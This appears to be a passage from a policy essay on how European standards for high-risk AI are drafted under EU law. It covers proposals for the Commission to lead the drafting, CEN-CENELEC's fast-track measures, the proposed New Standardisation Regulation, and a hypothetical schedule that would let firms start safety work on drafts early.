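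Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and the consultant Patricia Shaw want the Commission to do more of the writing, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Under their two-track proposal, standards bodies would still handle compatibility between products and minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would lead on subjects where people's interests conflict with the provider's, or where protecting those interests is politically contested. That would include much of the work on high-risk AI.

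This division makes sense because engineers can test whether two devices connect, but their expertise doesn't tell them how much unfairness a job applicant should have to accept. A Commission text could also be slow, though, since governments, companies and campaigners would continue the same argument elsewhere.

Others worry about how common specifications affect the standards system. KAN, the German workplace-safety commission, notes in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* that it has been critical of them since 2024. Sweden's national trade board, Kommerskollegium, warns in *Common Specifications* that extending them to more laws before the wider reform could create fragmentation and uncertainty. It also describes copyright as an unresolved problem. Experts assign the rights to their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, so the Commission may not be free to publish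 an unfinished draft as its own.

A fallback text from the Commission can help or hurt firms. If it might differ from the committee's draft, early work based on that draft becomes riskier. The Commission could largely remove that risk by promising to base the fallback on the latest public draft. This would also press the committee to finish, because members who stall would lose control of the final wording.

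The Commission can influence a committee without replacing its text. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, describe methods ranging from legal conditions and withdrawal of support to funding and persuasion. They warn that using these powers could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting. That risk is real, but a standard that arrives after the duties start also hurts the system's reputation.

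### Speed against consensus

Standards take a long time partly because companies stand to gain or lose from the result. Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) linked the slowdown at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) between 1993 and 2003 to the commercial growth of the internet. When participants had more money at stake, they had more reason to hold out for their preferred design.

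Simcoe used e-mail addresses to estimate how much of each working group's discussion came from companies. He also compared proposed standards with other IETF documents, which deal with similar technical problems but don't commit the industry to one design. More commercial participation was associated with longer delays mainly for the proposed standards. This makes it less likely that harder engineering explains the whole slowdown, although the most valuable standards may also be the hardest to write.

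If conflicts of interest cause much of the delay, asking experts to work faster will have a limited effect. CEN and CENELEC's emergency measures of October 2025 went further. They included a small drafting group and the option to skip the final vote and leave enquiry comments for the next version.

CEN-CENELEC defended this as an exceptional and temporary step. The wider working groups would still see each draft for final comments, and anyone could respond to the enquiry. But if someone finds a serious fault during the enquiry, the committee needs to fix it before companies rely on the text. Under the shortcut, the Commission might cite the standard before the fault is fixed, and systems that follow the faulty text would then have a presumption of conformity until the next version.

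Yeung and Shaw argued before this decision that well-resourced companies could already shape AI standards in their own interests because the process lacked public scrutiny and opportunities to take part. Their criticism applies here because a small group of the most active experts may well favour organisations that can pay someone to attend every meeting. The business federation BusinessEurope (2026) has also asked for a faster system that still keeps consensus as a core principle.

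The shortcut makes the enquiry draft a safer guide for early adopters. Whether they gain overall depends on how long the first version stays valid before the corrected one replaces it, which CEN and CENELEC did not specify in their announcement.

Greater openness could reduce some of the damage from moving quickly, because outsiders would find faults sooner. Firms outside the committee would also benefit, because they could start work from a draft instead of a title and a target date. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) announced the request for more openness described earlier. The Ombudsman's concern was public accountability, and she found that the Commission already reviews finished standards meaningfully.

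### The proposed standardisation regulation

The Commission's October 2026 proposal would write several of these devices into EU law. EUbusiness reports that it would:

- set clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests
- let interim documents support conformity while work on the full standard continues
- clarify when the Commission can use common specifications as a fallback
- allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, with safeguards.

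The change to interim documents could do the most for early safety work. A firm that followed one would have something to show the authorities and would need to guess less about the final text. But "support conformity" could mean anything from a full legal presumption to one useful piece of evidence. In the worked example, only protection close to a full presumption would reliably lead the firm to act.

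The proposal would also create free online collections of standards developed under EU law. If the collections include only cited standards, they will help firms comply but do little for firms deciding whether to start from a draft.

Small firms' representatives like the aims of the proposed New Standardisation Regulation more than its details. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, said the proposal risked reducing small firms' role to supporting EU legislation (EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026)). On 3 December, SMEunited and two other groups asked for stronger representation (Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026)).

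Their complaint is understandable, though the proposal strengthens standards bodies' obligations to involve small firms. Small Business Standards already leads the working group for the AI standards on risk management and quality management, and the EU gives it an average of €1.65 million a year for its work on all standards. But this representation doesn't give every small company time to read the drafts. Faster drafting could help, because the Commission lists the length and cost of the process among the main obstacles for such groups. It could also hurt them if it means shorter comment periods and more documents to follow.

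The proposal may come too late for the AI standards now in preparation. The Parliament and the member states would have to agree on it by December 2027 for it to take effect before the duties for stand-alone systems do.

### A worked schedule for one standard

The following hypothetical schedule, with invented dates, shows how a committee and lawmakers could combine these devices for a standard on AI risk management. Month 0 is when the Commission makes its request.

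| Month | What comes out | What may still change | Protection for early adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Free outline of the subjects | Everything | None |
| 6 | Free working draft, with a label on every clause | Mostly clauses without a "settled" label | None |
| 12 | Part 1: risk records, responsibilities and incident reports | Only errors, for three years | Authorities accept records in this format for those three years |
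| 18 | Part 2, trial version: test methods | Methods that give inconsistent results | Firms need not repeat valid tests on an unchanged system |
| 24 | Complete draft for public enquiry, including pass marks | Mainly the pass marks | Systems that meet the draft count as compliant until their next major update, or for two years after citation if that comes first |
| 30 | Final text, after a vote | Nothing in this version | As in month 24 |
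| 33 | Citation in the Official Journal | Nothing in this version | Presumption of conformity for systems that meet the final text |
| 45 | Duties start | Later versions, with notice | Any remaining transition time |

A committee could label each clause in a draft as settled, adjustable or open, much as the W3C warns about features at risk. It would reopen a settled clause only to fix a serious error, and would have to explain why. An adjustable clause would have a stable method, but its numbers might change. The committee could still rewrite or remove an open clause. Each new draft would list every settled clause that had changed, so firms could judge how far to trust the labels.

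Even reliable labels may not be enough to get a firm to act. Suppose a safeguard depends on ten settled clauses, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of changing. The chance that at least one changes is about 9.6 percent. If any change means redoing the whole safeguard at a cost of 70, the expected rework cost is 6.7, which is just too high for the firm in the worked example. If the firm can fix each clause separately for 7, the expected cost is only 0.7 and the firm acts. The committee should therefore write clauses that firms can meet and correct one at a time.

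A company that sells hiring software could use the outline to list the decisions its software affects. It could set up its records in month 12 and, in month 18, start testing whether the software rejects older applicants too often. By the time the committee proposed a pass mark, the company would have six months of results. It could then fix a large gap straight away and leave small adjustments until the final text.

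The start date gives companies the 12 months after citation that they said they needed. If the citation is late, the start date would move back by the same number of months, up to six. If the Commission still hasn't cited the standard by month 39, it would adopt the latest public draft as a common specification, with any corrections it considers essential. CEN and CENELEC would have to agree in month 0 to this use of their text.

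The schedule reaches publication after 30 months, faster than EN 18286, which took more than three years. This schedule could fail first if the committee labels a clause settled and the Commission later finds that the clause doesn't match the law. The Commission found problems with scope and structure when it reviewed the AI drafts in 2025, so its officials should review each settled clause before firms rely on it. Seven Commission officials were already registered as observers on the AI committee in early 2026.

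Companies may also set up the records in month 12, show them to customers, and then delay or skip testing. To discourage this, authorities could stop protecting the records of companies that haven't started testing by month 24. Small companies would probably need money or shared test facilities to meet that deadline, and without this help the schedule would favour their larger competitors.

The pass marks are the most likely cause of a long delay, because a strict limit might force some companies to rebuild their products while others already meet it. The committee could let the Commission set the pass marks and finish the test methods without waiting for its decision. Companies could then measure the harm while the Commission decided how much to allow.

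Legislators could also withdraw the protection, as Colorado's did, and companies that had built to the draft would then have to pay for the rework.
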